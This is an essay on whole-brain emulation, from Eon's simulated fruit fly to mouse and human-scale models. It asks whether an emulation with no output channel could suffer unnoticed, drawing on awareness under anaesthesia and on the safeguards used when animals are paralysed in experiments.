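Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced on X that the company had uploaded a fruit fly. Preserving Hope's *No, we haven’t uploaded a fly yet* objects that the body, rather than the brain model, produces most of the behaviour. Eon's brain model sends a "go forward" signal, and a controller with walking already built in moves the six legs. In a real fly, about 15,000 neurons in the nerve cord control the legs, and Eon simulates none of them. A short script that made the body groom if dusty, feed if it touched sugar and otherwise walk would produce much the same video.

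Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* adds that even random signals could look like fly behaviour after passing through such a capable body. Its other main objection is that an upload should reproduce the internal activity of a particular animal, including its memories. Eon has not shown that its model does this.

Andregg told The Verge that uploading comes in levels. Preserving Hope replies that, by this definition, Shiu's model was already a partial upload before Eon gave it a body. In its technical post, Eon concedes most of the scientific points and describes the fly as a platform for research and demonstration.

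The critics are right that the simulated fly is not an upload, but the brain model does contribute something, because it selects the behaviours. A better test would put the simulated fly in situations where cues conflict, such as dust building up while it eats, and compare its choices with those of real flies and of a simple script. For now, the most lifelike part of the demonstration is the walking, which comes from software that nobody expects to feel anything.

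### Mouse and human simulations

The most detailed large simulation of a mammal's brain covers the whole mouse cortex and runs on the Japanese supercomputer Fugaku. It has 26 billion synapses and 86 connected regions, according to the University of Electro-Communications (2025). GeekWire reported in November 2025 that each simulated neuron consists of hundreds of compartments, and that Fugaku needs up to 32 seconds to simulate one second of activity.

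An animation from the Allen Institute, which helped build the model, shows the cortex in a resting state. Published descriptions mention no body or motor output. Anton Arkhipov, one of the researchers, told GeekWire that the model also lacks plasticity, the effects of neuromodulators and detailed sensory input. He warned that running a brain model on a supercomputer does not make it complete or accurate. The Allen Institute's model covers only the cortex, so it has no brainstem to generate an urge to breathe.

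Human-scale networks follow real wiring far less closely than Shiu's fly model does. *CerebroSim* (Feng, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 86 billion neurons and 100 trillion synapses running on a Chinese supercomputer. It has more than 600,000 times as many neurons as the fly model, but its structure comes from brain scans, which cannot show individual synapses.

An earlier human-scale system, the Digital Twin Brain, has an output more closely related to emotion. Lu and colleagues fitted its 86 billion simple neurons to brain scans of people looking at pictures, then trained the system to predict how those people had rated the pictures emotionally. The predictions correlated with the real ratings at 0.66. This output estimates what a participant felt and gives no evidence that the model felt anything.

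The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly* reported in March 2026 that Eon aimed to emulate a mouse brain of 70 million neurons within two years. That looks very optimistic, because the Allen Institute reported in May 2026 that scientists expected even full fly and zebrafish emulations to take three to eight years, and a human one probably a few decades.

The largest piece of mouse brain that researchers have densely mapped is about a cubic millimetre, or 0.2% of the whole. Zanichelli's group estimate that imaging an entire mouse brain within five years would take 40 to 50 advanced electron microscopes. AI is making the maps much faster to correct, but someone still has to image the tissue. Eon could meet its deadline by defining "emulation" more loosely, as it did with "upload".

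The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) describes a Stanford University project to train a model of the human brain on data that scientists will collect over five years, and reports doubts about whether the project is useful or feasible. A model trained this way might predict brain activity well and still be a simulation rather than an emulation.

### What is known about experience in these systems

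Nobody knows whether any of these systems has experiences. There is no agreed test for experience in software, and Zanichelli's survey excludes consciousness by design. None of the published results described here is evidence of pain or fear.

The fly model has no spontaneous activity, and neither it nor the mouse cortex model has plasticity or realistic neuromodulators. Mood in animals depends on neuromodulators, so suffering in these models seems unlikely. But it cannot be ruled out, because nobody has established which features of a brain are necessary for experience.

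### Whether an emulation needs a body

Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish the question of whether an emulation needs a body at all, physical or virtual, from the question of how closely that body must match the original.

One argument for giving an emulation a body is that losing sensation or movement can damage brain function, so a brain may need constant interaction to stay stable. A generic body might not be enough, because people learn to move with limbs of a particular length and weight and might lose those skills in a different body. Hormones and other chemicals from the body also affect temperament and drives.

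Some people argue that an approximate body would be enough for an emulation, since people can lose limbs or hear through an artificial cochlea and remain the same people. On this view, an emulation might need only a working feedback loop that it could adapt to. But adapting requires plasticity, which many current models lack. A model with fixed connections cannot learn to make sense of new signals as someone with a new cochlear implant can.

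This debate is mainly about whether an emulation would work properly and preserve someone's identity. A short run without a body might be acceptable on both counts and still distress the emulation.

### Testing fidelity without behaviour

The lack of a body also makes an emulation harder to check. One proposal, the embodied Turing test, would count an emulation as successful if its virtual animal behaved just like a real one. An emulation with no output could not take this test, however accurate its internal activity. Eon's fly does have a body, but a good body could help a poor brain model pass. Zanichelli's group conclude that behaviour alone cannot confirm that an emulation works as a brain does.

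Other tests examine neural activity directly. In ZAPBench, a model receives 10 seconds of recorded activity from a larval zebrafish and predicts the next 30 seconds for more than 70,000 neurons. The score is the average error per neuron, so a model could score well even if its predictions were badly wrong for a small group of neurons, such as one responsible for fear. If the errors in 1% of neurons were ten times as large as in the rest, the average error would be only 9% higher than if those neurons were predicted as accurately as the rest.

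An emulation that cannot move receives different sensations than a moving animal does, so a fair comparison would need recordings from an animal that was awake and unable to move.

Researchers can also activate or silence the same neurons in the emulation and in a living animal, then compare the effects. Some of the checks on Shiu's model did this. Such tests are probably the most useful for an emulation without output, because they do not require behaviour and can target a particular circuit. Even a perfect result would show only that the circuits work alike, which may not imply similar experience.

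### Four designs and what they might feel like

Suppose a future emulation includes perception, memory and fear, and can feel. Its builders send it the signals a burned hand would produce, to check that its sensory regions respond. The table applies the three explanations of distress in paralysed patients to four possible designs. These predictions are untested inferences.

| Design | Motor mismatch | Appraisal | Air hunger |
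|---|---|---|---|
| Software discards motor commands | Strong | Fear likely if the emulation cannot explain its paralysis | Possibly severe |
| Simulated body responds to commands | Weak if the feedback is accurate | No fear of paralysis, but other fears possible | Little if simulated breathing works |
| Motor regions absent | None | Fear possible | Possible if breathing circuits remain |
| Motor regions and bodily sensation absent | None | Fear possible, including a belief that it is dead | Probably none |

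If the software discards motor commands, the emulation tries to pull its hand away but keeps receiving sensory signals that the hand has not moved and is still burning. Pandit's theory predicts rising arousal, which could continue as long as the software runs. Appraisal theory predicts fear if the emulation notices that it cannot move and thinks something terrible has happened. An explanation might help if the emulation can hear and understand it, but some of the well-informed volunteers in Cairns still panicked.

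An emulation's air hunger would depend partly on the carbon dioxide level its engineers choose. A modest rise in carbon dioxide caused severe air hunger in Banzett's paralysed volunteers, so a small error in simulated blood chemistry could make an emulation with working breathing circuits feel suffocated. A person who cannot breathe soon loses consciousness, but an emulation would do so only if its builders had also modelled the effects of suffocation on the brain.

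A simulated body removes much of this problem because, for example, the emulation can pull its virtual hand away to stop the burning. Experimenters already do something similar with living zebrafish. They hold the fish's head still, record signals from its motor nerves, and move the images it sees in response to its attempts to swim.

The feedback would have to be fast and accurate, or some mismatch could remain. Eon's team chose some of the links between neurons and movement by hand, and say that updating every 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours.

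An emulation with a virtual body would be more like a dreamer than a paralysed patient. A dreamer's muscles are blocked, but the dreamer may still feel as if they are running or speaking. Dreams can be terrifying, and an emulation might also become frightened if it called for help in its virtual world and nobody answered. If nobody was watching that world, its distress would be as invisible as a paralysed patient's.

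Without motor regions, the emulation would produce no motor commands, so it would have no motor mismatch. But if Guillery was right about the links between sensation and movement, removing these regions might also make the emulation perceive less, or it might not be conscious at all.

Appraisal theory is less reassuring, because an emulation without motor commands might still understand that it was trapped. The man with ALS who spelled using a tone clearly had wishes and opinions, even though he produced no consistent brain signal when he tried to move. Whether the emulation felt short of breath would depend on whether its builders had treated the brainstem's breathing circuits as motor regions and left them out.

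If bodily sensation is missing too, nothing in the emulation can receive the burn signals. The emulation would probably not feel air hunger either, because it would receive no signals about its blood gases. It might still hear, remember and think. It could conclude that it was dead, as two patients in the UK audit did, or be distressed at being "alive only in the head", as another was. Over longer periods, the lack of input might also disrupt its brain activity, and none of the three explanations predicts how that would feel.

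The design that discards motor commands most resembles being awake but paralysed during surgery. In both cases the brain sends commands, nothing moves, and the brain still senses a body. But a patient's heart can still race and their eyes can still water, while the emulation would have neither response unless its builders simulated them.

The existing fly models do not exactly match any of these designs. Shiu's model produces commands that no body receives, but it also gets no sensory feedback from a motionless body to contradict them. Eon's fly receives simulated feedback when it walks or eats, but its escape commands have no effect.

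## Does the comparison hold for a partial emulation?

Surgical patients can be terrified while the people in the room see nothing wrong. Donna, whose story Medical Xpress (2019) published, remembers expecting to die on the operating table "because no one's even noticing what's going on". More than ten years later she still had two or three nightmares a night.

Nobody seems to have worked out in print what cases like hers imply for a brain emulation. Deverett (2023), an anaesthetist, comes closest in *Anesthesia for non-traditional consciousness*, where he asks how his profession's methods might apply to minds that are neither human nor animal. In one of his examples, engineers updating a conscious AI system switch off some of its modules without first pausing its experience. He warns that this could be disturbing for the system and could teach it to behave irrationally. He does not discuss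 emulations that lack outputs, so the argument below is reconstructed from the medical evidence and from what philosophers have written about emulations in general.

### The argument in four steps

1. A brain can be in distress without producing any behaviour that others can see.
2. Some partial emulations would keep the processes that produce distress.
3. If such an emulation had no output channel, people watching for signs of distress would miss it.
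4. Its silence is therefore no assurance that it is not suffering.

The first premise is secure, because some patients really are aware while paralysed under anaesthesia. *Anesthesia and Consciousness* (Gennaro, 2018) mentions the name "inverse zombie problem" for such cases. An inverse zombie has experiences but shows no sign of them, the reverse of the imaginary zombie in philosophy, which behaves just like a conscious person but experiences nothing.

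The third premise follows almost directly from the definition of an output channel. It leaves open whether researchers could find the distress in a record of the emulation's internal activity.

Bayes' rule makes the conclusion more exact:

P(distress | silence) = P(distress) × P(silence | distress) ÷ P(silence)

An emulation without an output channel is silent whether or not it is in distress, so P(silence | distress) and P(silence) both equal 1. Bayes' rule then reduces to P(distress | silence) = P(distress), which means silence is not evidence for or against distress. If a team put the chance of distress at 1% before starting the software, it should still put it at 1% after a year of silence.

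Most of the disagreement is therefore about the second premise.

### Sandberg's principle of analogy

Sandberg proposed that, in uncertain cases, people should assume that an emulation "could have the same mental properties as the original system" (quoted in BioEdge) and treat it accordingly. A researcher who would need permission to pinch a rat's tail should hesitate before doing the same to an emulated rat.

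The rule does not apply when there is evidence that the emulation differs from the animal. Asked for examples in Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg suggested internal electrical activity unlike the real animal's or, less comfortably, the counterpart of an epileptic seizure, when there is probably no consciousness. Both examples concern activity inside the emulation, so a lack of behaviour would not count as either.

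A partial emulation has no obvious "original system", because no healthy animal lacks the same parts. If the software includes nearly the whole brain but discards its motor commands, the best match is a paralysed patient, and the medical evidence shows what such a patient can feel. If the motor regions are missing too, the closest match is someone with a brain injury. An isolated piece of visual cortex has no living counterpart that could report what it experiences. The principle therefore gives less guidance as more of the brain is missing.

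In a talk at the GF2045 congress in New York, reported in Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain inside a computer?*, Sandberg said that an emulation might be "unable to express its wishes". He then asked when people should "pull the plug" on such an emulation, and whether they should store it indefinitely instead. He did not say why it would be unable to express itself, and may have been thinking of damage as much as missing outputs. In either case, its operators would have to decide whether to end its existence, and could not ask it what it wanted.

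### Artificial suffering and vulnerability

The philosopher Thomas Metzinger (2013) argues in *Two Principles for Robot Ethics* that people should not create conscious suffering in artificial systems, or even risk it, without good reasons. He imagines a grant application to breed human infants with cognitive, emotional and perceptual deficits so that scientists can study their development. Any decent ethics committee would refuse it. He predicts that the first conscious machines would be much like those infants, because their engineers would make mistakes. The machines would see and hear badly and have trouble controlling their movements. They would probably also have many negative emotions because they failed to regulate themselves, and people might not recognise these emotions. Suffering could therefore begin before the machines' makers knew that it was possible.

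The prediction about deficits fits a partial emulation well. The prediction about emotions is much less certain, because a fault can also remove a bad feeling. The epilepsy patients who stopped breathing when researchers stimulated the amygdala, for example, felt no alarm. Metzinger gives a reason to expect early emulations to work badly, but little evidence that they would usually suffer as a result.

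Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, describes Metzinger as favouring an outright ban on research into artificial consciousness, although the 2013 principle allows exceptions. Chomanski himself sets hidden suffering aside and considers how dependent emulations would be on other people. He borrows a definition from the philosopher Nicholas Vrousalis, under which B is vulnerable to A if three things are true:

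- B lacks something it needs in order to flourish.
- B can get it only from A.
- A is free to withhold it.

Someone is less vulnerable if more people could supply what they need, if the need is less important, or if rules limit the choices of whoever they depend on. Emulations would be extremely vulnerable, because anyone with access to their computer could change or delete them. Chomanski compares them to very small children, except that their dependence might never end. They also could not have agreed to this dependence before they existed, whereas an airline passenger chooses to depend on the pilot.

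If the emulation also has no output channel, even a well-meaning operator might leave it suffering, not knowing that it needs relief.

One of Chomanski's solutions is to let emulations earn money and pay competing agencies to protect them. He accepts that this probably would not work for emulated animals, which cannot easily communicate their choices or sign contracts. A human emulation without outputs would have the same problem, even if it could think as well as the person it was copied from.

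### Software might feel nothing

According to Chomanski, the philosopher Eric Mandelbaum has raised the possibility that consciousness depends on how real neurons convert information between electrical and chemical forms. If so, an emulation that copied only the pattern of firing would lack something consciousness requires, and the second premise would be false for most proposed emulations.

Nobody can currently show that he is wrong, but his objection applies equally to an emulation that can speak. An accurate copy of a person's brain would say that it was conscious and in pain whether or not it felt anything, because it would have the same speech-producing circuits as the person. The objection lowers the chance that any emulation can suffer, so anyone who uses it to dismiss a silent emulation should be just as willing to ignore one that screams.

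### What a fragment might lack

A paralysing drug barely affects the patient's brain, whereas a partial emulation leaves out part of the brain. The missing part might be needed for an experience to be unpleasant, or for the system to have experiences at all.

Anaesthesia provides some evidence for this objection. Gennaro cites a study in which the primary visual and auditory areas of the cortex stayed active while propofol kept people unconscious. He concludes that activity in these areas is not enough for conscious seeing or hearing. On his theory, a mental state becomes conscious only when the brain has a higher-order thought about that state, which requires other regions. He adds that fear and pain depend on structures in several parts of the brain, including the amygdala, the hypothalamus and the cingulate gyrus.

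Mehta and Mashour, whom Gennaro criticises, prefer a theory in which a representation of the world is conscious if the person can use it directly to choose actions, form beliefs and plan. On either theory, an emulated sensory cortex by itself would feel nothing, even if it responded to burn signals. On the second theory, it also matters which motor parts are missing. An emulation that chooses actions but cannot carry them out could still meet its conditions. If the regions that choose actions are absent, the emulation might still form beliefs, but it is unclear whether that would be enough.

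Conscious pain does not always involve suffering. People who receive morphine after pain has started sometimes say that the pain is as intense as before but no longer bothers them. A partial emulation might likewise reproduce the sensation of a burn without the circuits that make a person mind it.

These points are a good reason not to worry much about a simulated retina or visual cortex. They are a weaker reason when the emulation covers almost everything above the spinal cord, and the second premise concerns only some partial emulations.

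The difficult cases lie in between. In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) describe a fictional emulation called Emma, which a company builds by combining scans of thousands of people. At first her processing is so disordered that she hardly has beliefs or desires. Later she resembles someone who is dreaming or psychotic. They think she plausibly has sensations and emotions at this stage, although she still cannot do useful work.

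Nightmares, unlike the story about Emma, are evidence that a mind can feel intense fear without thinking clearly. An unfinished emulation might also lack the circuits that normally calm fear. Nobody knows how much of a brain is needed for such fear to be possible. The objection therefore rules out the second premise for the smallest fragments and leaves it uncertain for larger ones.

### Expecting to move, and needing to breathe

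Patients who wake during surgery are adults who have moved all their lives and expected to be unconscious. Their horror might come largely from the contrast between what they expected and what happened. A system that had never moved would have no such expectation.

Whether this applies to an emulation depends on where it came from. The connections in an adult's brain store that person's habits and expectations, so an accurate scan would copy them. The last thing the emulation remembers might be lying down for the scan, before it finds that its hand will not move. If the person had volunteered and knew what to expect, the emulation would be in a similar position to the Cairns anaesthetists, some of whom panicked anyway.

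The objection is stronger for an emulation that engineers assemble from averages, as they did with Emma, because it might never have learned to expect a body. But distress does not always require an expectation of movement. The patient who felt "alive only in the head" was severely distressed despite denying any feeling of paralysis.

An emulation also has no need to breathe, so it cannot suffocate as a paralysed patient can. But any breathing circuits it included could still produce air hunger, and an emulation with human memories might not know that it no longer needed air.

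### A complete record still needs interpreting

Researchers could save the activity of every simulated neuron, while an anaesthetist usually has a few electrodes on the patient's forehead. *The Mousing Problem* (2026), a preprint inspired by Eon's virtual fly, argues that brain emulation therefore makes digital suffering measurable. This is the best reason to think an emulation would be safer than a paralysed patient.

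But a complete record does not identify which activity is fear or pain. Deverett divides the evidence that anaesthetists use into three kinds: communication with the patient, measurements of the brain processes thought to produce consciousness, and consequences of an experience, such as a rise in blood pressure. An emulation without outputs cannot communicate, and one without a simulated body has no blood pressure. Deverett suggests looking for other consequences in artificial systems, such as unusually high energy use, or a departure from the system's normal state that persists despite attempts to correct it. Both could have causes other than distress.

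That leaves the brain processes. Deverett says EEG monitors help anaesthetists judge how far a drug has disrupted consciousness but are often inadequate for determining what the patient is experiencing. No reliable method yet exists for measuring pain processing directly.

To build a detector for fear, researchers would probably record brain activity while people rated how frightened they were, find a pattern that varied with the ratings, and then look for it in the emulation. The Digital Twin Brain's predictions of emotion came from a similar process. The detector would therefore depend on people's reports, even if the emulation could not give any. With animals, researchers would have to use behaviour instead of reports.

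Like the monitors that misread awake volunteers, the detector might depend on something that is missing in a partial emulation. Part of the pattern it detects might come from preparing to speak or run away, so it could miss fear in an emulation without motor regions. It could also give a false alarm if an emulation reproduced activity in the amygdala but lacked the other regions needed to turn that activity into conscious fear.

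Even so, a record of the emulation's activity is much better than no evidence. If that activity closely matched a frightened person's throughout the brain, and responded in the same way when researchers stimulated or silenced particular circuits, the team would have a strong reason to stop. If the circuits for fear and pain showed no activity, that would be some reassurance. Researchers could also connect an output channel to a copy of the emulation and ask it how it felt, which no anaesthetist can do with a patient. But being able to communicate may itself reduce distress, so the copy's answer might not reflect how the original felt.

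### Erasing memories and making copies

After a bad run, the operators could restore the emulation to an earlier state. In Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*, Sandberg imagines an emulation that is destroyed and then restored from a backup, losing only its most recent memories. He calls this a partial death, which may not be as bad as an ordinary one.

Like Parfit's amnesia drug, restoring a backup would prevent later trauma but would not undo the distress that had already happened.

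Resetting could also make distress worse overall. Someone who has been through paralysis once knows that it ends, which might have helped the Cairns volunteers in their second session. An emulation restored to the same state before every test would never have that knowledge, and would experience each test as its first. A team that ran 500 tests of ten subjective minutes each would put it through about 83 hours of experience in total.

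The tests could run at the same time on five hundred copies. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* points out that software is quick and easy to copy exactly if enough hardware is available. A fault that distressed one copy would probably distress them all, since they would start in the same state.

Erasing memories also removes evidence. If engineers restored an emulation from an old backup and only then gave it an output channel, it could not tell them about runs made after that backup.

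### Eight hours at a thousand times normal speed

Suppose that a team leaves an emulation running for an eight-hour working day, at 1,000 times the speed of a living brain. The simulated time is

8 hours × 1,000 = 8,000 hours, and 8,000 ÷ 24 ≈ 333 days

If the emulation is conscious and its experience keeps pace with its simulated neurons, it will have lived through about 11 months. The table gives the same calculation for other speeds, and shows how much time would pass for the emulation while an operator took one minute to react to a warning:

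| Speed compared with a living brain | Subjective time in eight hours | Subjective time in one minute |
|---|---|---|
| 1/32 | 15 minutes | 2 seconds |
| 1 | 8 hours | 1 minute |
| 1,000 | 333 days | 17 hours |
| 1,000,000 | About 900 years | Almost 2 years |

The top row is the slowest speed that GeekWire reported for the mouse cortex simulation on Fugaku. The bottom row is a speed that Ars Technica says software brains could easily reach. Emma's makers put her through about 10 million subjective years of testing in under two calendar years. If she were a single emulation rather than many copies running at once, that would require at least 5 million times normal speed.

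Today's most detailed large simulations are closer to the top of the table. At the slowest speed, an emulation would experience only 15 minutes in a whole working day, as long as the longest drug-error case in the UK audit. At 1,000 times normal speed, it would live through the same 15 minutes in less than a second, before anyone could react. A complete record would help little unless software checked it automatically.

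In most surgical cases, awareness lasts seconds or minutes, so these cases cannot show what 333 days would feel like, including whether distress would increase, fade or change into something else.

Evidence from other kinds of paralysis is also inconclusive. Most locked-in patients who answered surveys were fairly content, but they could communicate. People with sleep paralysis often remain frightened even after many episodes.

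If an emulation's connections were fixed, it could not learn to live with its condition as a locked-in patient might. An emulation also might not become exhausted unless its builders had simulated fatigue. It is therefore wrong to calculate its suffering over 333 days of exposure by multiplying the distress of a three-minute episode by the number of three-minute periods in that time.

### Possible, but how probable?

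Awake paralysis proves that distress can exist without behaviour. One well-documented patient would be enough to prove it, and there are many. It does not give the probability that a particular silent emulation is in distress, which is the product of three others:

P(distress) = P(it has experiences) × P(it has the processes for distress, if it has experiences) × P(its situation causes distress, if both are true)

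Surgical studies bear mainly on the last of these, and only loosely, because emulations would differ from patients in their design and circumstances.

Suppose, for illustration, that the second probability is 30% and the third is 40%. If the emulation has a 50% chance of having experiences, the overall chance of distress is 6%. If that chance is 0.1%, the overall chance is 0.012%, which is 500 times lower. Serious people could defend either 50% or 0.1%, and no study of paralysed patients can show which is closer to the truth.

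The philosophers recommend caution even without a precise probability. Sandberg's principle applies if an emulation *could* have the same mental properties as the original. Bradley and Saad think a system merits moral consideration if there is a non-negligible probability that it has interests of its own. Metzinger objects even to risking suffering without good reasons. But none of these principles specifies how much research a team should give up to avoid a 0.012% chance of distress.

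Even a very small chance that software can have experiences could matter if many emulations were running, because the answer would largely apply to all of them at once. Suppose there are 1,000 different silent emulations and a 0.1% chance that software of this kind can have experiences. On the figures above, it is by far most likely that none of them suffers, but there is also a 1 in 1,000 chance that about 120 are in distress at the same time.

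## Safeguards from anaesthesia and animal research

Anaesthetists cannot reliably tell whether a paralysed patient is awake, so much of their safety advice covers what to do before the patient is paralysed. Rules for animal experiments take a similar approach. Some of these precautions would suit an emulation project, but others depend on drugs that make a patient unconscious, and the only equivalent for an emulation may be stopping the software.

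### What the UK audit recommended

NAP5 ended with 64 recommendations, which Cook and Pandit address to national bodies, hospitals and individual anaesthetists. Before surgery, the anaesthetist should decide whether the patient needs a paralysing drug and, if so, how deep the block should be and how long it should last. They should also warn the patient that they may briefly feel weak or unable to move at the start or end of the anaesthetic. After giving the hypnotic, they should check that the patient no longer responds to a spoken command or to a push on the jaw. They should give the paralysing drug only after these checks, because it would make both useless.

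During the operation, pulses from a nerve stimulator show how deep the block is. A later handbook, summarised by Patient Safety Learning, advises using the stimulator to find the smallest dose that lets the surgeon work. At the end, patients should stay anaesthetised until their strength returns, which requires at least a train-of-four ratio above 0.9 plus other signs such as unaided breathing and movement on command. The extra signs are a sensible precaution because the Leiden experiment found symptoms of weakness at ratios as high as 0.97. The audit panel thought that failure to use a stimulator had caused or contributed to half of the reports from this stage.

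If anyone suspects that a patient is awake, the anaesthetist should speak to the patient at once and give more anaesthetic. After a syringe swap, staff should tell the patient that they know what has happened, that the paralysis will wear off and that the patient is safe. They should then anaesthetise the patient before reversing the paralysis. Cook and Pandit find it "difficult to conceive of any justification for keeping a paralysed patient conscious".

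NAP5 could not test this advice, because it did not compare anaesthetists who followed a rule with those who did not. Randomised trials of brain monitors have had mixed results. Lennertz's study of young adults provides some observational support for keeping the anaesthetic going without a gap. Pandit and colleagues rely on individual cases to support immediate reassurance. The evidence for warning patients is similar, and a thorough warning did not protect every volunteer in Cairns.

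The table gives a possible counterpart of each rule for an emulation:

| Rule for patients | Counterpart for an emulation | Where it fails to carry over |
|---|---|---|
| Paralyse only when necessary | Run without outputs only when the experiment requires it | Outputs may be missing because nobody has built them yet |
| Ensure unconsciousness first | Keep the emulation in a state like deep sleep until its outputs work | Nobody knows which simulated states are unconscious |
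| Monitor the block | Send test signals along the motor pathways and check that they arrive | A working pathway does not show whether anyone is using it |
| Warn the patient | Explain the risk to a volunteer before the scan | An emulated animal, or one built from averages, cannot receive a warning |
| Speak at once | Send an explanation through simulated hearing | The emulation may not understand speech, and the operators must first suspect distress |

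### Paralysing drugs in animal experiments

Neuroscientists sometimes paralyse animals to keep their eyes still during vision experiments, according to *Neuromuscular Blocking Drugs* (University of California, San Francisco, 2023). Paralysis hides the usual signs of pain, and the animal cannot describe the experience afterwards.

In the United States, a committee at each research institution must approve animal experiments. Under the federal regulations in eCFR's *Institutional Animal Care and Use Committee (IACUC)*, procedures likely to cause more than slight or momentary pain or distress must "not include the use of paralytics without anesthesia". Scientists may withhold painkillers if they justify it in writing, but the clause on paralytics has no such exception.

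The clause leaves open whether paralysis is itself distressing. The National Research Council's *Prolonged Nonsurvival Studies* (2003) quotes guidance that accepted paralysing conscious, ventilated animals for some painless studies if a committee had carefully reviewed the plan. The guidance also warned that conscious paralysis was believed to cause acute stress, and that people can find it distressing.

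UNC-Chapel Hill's *Monitoring Animals on Neuromuscular Blocking Agents (NMB) Standard* also quotes the warning from the 2011 edition of the main American guide to laboratory animal care. The quoted passage describes using the drugs during surgery under general anaesthesia and does not repeat the allowance for conscious animals. A ninth edition of the guide is planned, according to the National Academies' *Update of the Guide for the Care and Use of Laboratory Animals*.

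The American guidance is a precedent for the argument about emulations, because it uses people's accounts of paralysis to protect animals that cannot give their own. But the step from a person to a cat is much smaller than the step to software, because a cat has the same kind of neurons as a person and a similar stress response.

Under British law, researchers may use paralysing drugs only if both their personal licence and the project licence specifically permit it. Under *The Animals (Scientific Procedures) Act 1986 Amendment Regulations 2012* (2012), the government can grant that permission only if the project cannot achieve its purpose without the drug. The researcher must combine the drug with whatever level of anaesthesia or analgesia the project licence sets.

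The European Union directive on animal experiments bans giving animals "any drug to stop or restrict their showing pain" without adequate anaesthesia or analgesia. Researchers who use such a drug must justify it and describe how they will relieve the pain. This rule is a good model for emulations because it applies to any drug that hides pain, however it works.

The British and European rules both mention analgesia as an alternative to anaesthesia, so on paper a researcher could paralyse an animal that was free of pain but awake. Pain relief alone would be a poor safeguard, since several patients in the audit's drug-error cases were terrified without any surgical pain. UCLA's own policy requires surgical anaesthesia, so that the animal is unaware of being paralysed.

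### Showing that a paralysed animal is anaesthetised

The most useful test takes place while the animal can still move. At UCLA, researchers must show a veterinarian that the anaesthetic works without the paralysing drug, and that the animal does not try to escape. They must also begin the procedure before giving the drug. UCSF requires a painful stimulus such as a toe pinch, and considers the anaesthetic too light for paralysis if the animal's heart rate rises by 20% or more within a minute. After any surgery, the animal must have at least 15 minutes of stable anaesthesia before it receives the drug.

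Once the animal is paralysed, the staff rely on indirect signs. UCLA tells them to assume pain and deepen the anaesthesia if heart rate or blood pressure rises by 20% without another explanation. UNC-Chapel Hill uses a threshold of 10–20%. These checks are probably much weaker than the test before paralysis, because heart rate is a poor guide to awareness in people.

Testing the anaesthetic before paralysis is of little use if conditions then change. Some long recordings of brain activity require lighter anaesthesia after several hours. In that case, UCSF requires researchers to stop the paralysing drug first, so that they can check the animal's muscle responses to see whether the anaesthetic is sufficient before paralysing it again.

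An emulation team could copy this sequence by testing its distress detector on a version with working outputs before removing them. But removing the outputs may change an emulation's activity much more than a paralysing drug changes an animal's brain activity, so a successful test beforehand would be less reassuring than it is in animals.

### What Sandberg and others propose

Sandberg's advice on emulated animals follows from his principle of analogy. He told Live Science that researchers might give them virtual painkillers or leave out their pain systems. Gizmodo reports that he also wants emulations to have a good quality of life, and adds that they might need a more interesting simulated environment if they are bored.

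For human emulations, Sandberg mainly proposes legal and technical safeguards. Chomanski quotes him as suggesting that emulated people should have strict privacy and either own the hardware they run on or have legal protection for it. Encryption or tamper-resistant hardware might help. These measures would protect an emulation that can speak for itself, but they could endanger a silent one, because nobody could discover its distress without being allowed to inspect its internal states.

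Bradley and Saad go further and argue that developers should delay emulations that merit moral consideration until they have resolved the ethical problems. Delay would prevent the harm entirely, but it would also mean losing or postponing any medical and scientific benefits emulations might bring.

### Connecting outputs before emotions

Engineers could build and test an output channel before switching on the emulation's circuits for pain and fear. This is the closest counterpart to checking for unconsciousness before paralysis. They could first activate the emulation's motor neurons and check that a virtual hand moves, much as a nerve stimulator makes a thumb twitch. They could then check that the emulation can use the channel on its own, for example by moving the hand towards a target.

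The main drawback of this rule is that the team must do extra work on the motor system and virtual body before it can study emotion. Sandberg and Bostrom do not expect simulating a body to be a major bottleneck, so the delay might be modest for a nearly complete brain. The rule makes little sense for a small piece of cortex, which would have nothing to communicate even if engineers gave it a way to do so.

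This test has a weakness, because an emulation without emotional circuits may have no reason to do anything. Engineers might have to switch those circuits on before they could show that the emulation can use the channel, although the test was supposed to come first. They could add the circuits gradually and repeat the test each time, but they would still be taking the first few steps without knowing whether the emulation could use the channel.

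The channel also has to suit what the emulation can do. For example, a virtual hand might have been useless to the man with ALS who spelled with a tone. A team could offer several channels, such as movement, speech and a tone.

### Asking instead of waiting

Anaesthetised patients with one hand left unparalysed rarely signal with it until someone speaks to them, so an emulation's operators should ask it questions instead of waiting for a complaint. They could start with ten yes-or-no questions whose answers they know. The chance of guessing all ten correctly is 1 in 1,024, so a perfect score would be good evidence that the emulation understands and can reply. They could then ask about pain and fear separately, which the double hand squeeze used by patients in the operating theatre did not allow.

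At high speeds, software would have to send the questions. An emulation running at 1,000 times normal speed would need one every 0.06 seconds to avoid waiting more than a minute of its own time between questions. The questions would also interrupt any experiment that depended on leaving the emulation undisturbed.

This method works best for emulated adult humans, who could answer but need it least. An emulated mouse would need training, and an incoherent early emulation might not understand the question, so operators would be wrong to treat a missing answer as a "no".

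### Removing the distress, or only its signs

Virtual painkillers could weaken the simulated connections that carry pain signals, or imitate a drug's effect on particular receptors. Many current models lack the chemical detail for the second method. Leaving out pain and fear circuits would be simpler, but the emulation would be useless for studying pain or anxiety and might behave differently in other ways.

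Nobody knows exactly which circuits to remove. Silencing the amygdala might prevent fear, or it might only remove the activity that the team's detector measures. In the second case, the emulation would resemble a patient whose anaesthetist responded to movement by giving more paralysing drug but no more anaesthetic.

A team under pressure to show that its emulation is not suffering could end up hiding distress from its detector without intending to deceive anyone. Suppose engineers try 100 changes on a distressed emulation. Five remove the distress, 20 only hide it from the detector, and 75 have no effect. If the engineers accept every change that makes the detector read zero, they will accept 25, and 20 of those (80%) will leave the emulation suffering. Better engineering would not help if they still chose changes by the detector's reading alone.

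One defence is to adapt the European rule by banning any change that hides signs of distress unless the team can show it also removes the distress. The team could try the virtual painkiller while the emulation can still move and speak. If the emulation stops pulling its hand away from a burn signal, can still move, and says the burn no longer hurts, the painkiller is probably doing more than hiding signs of distress. A second detector, which the engineers never see while making changes, would be another check. Both tests may require deliberately causing some pain, so the team should start with the counterpart of a toe pinch.

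### Limits on time and rules for stopping

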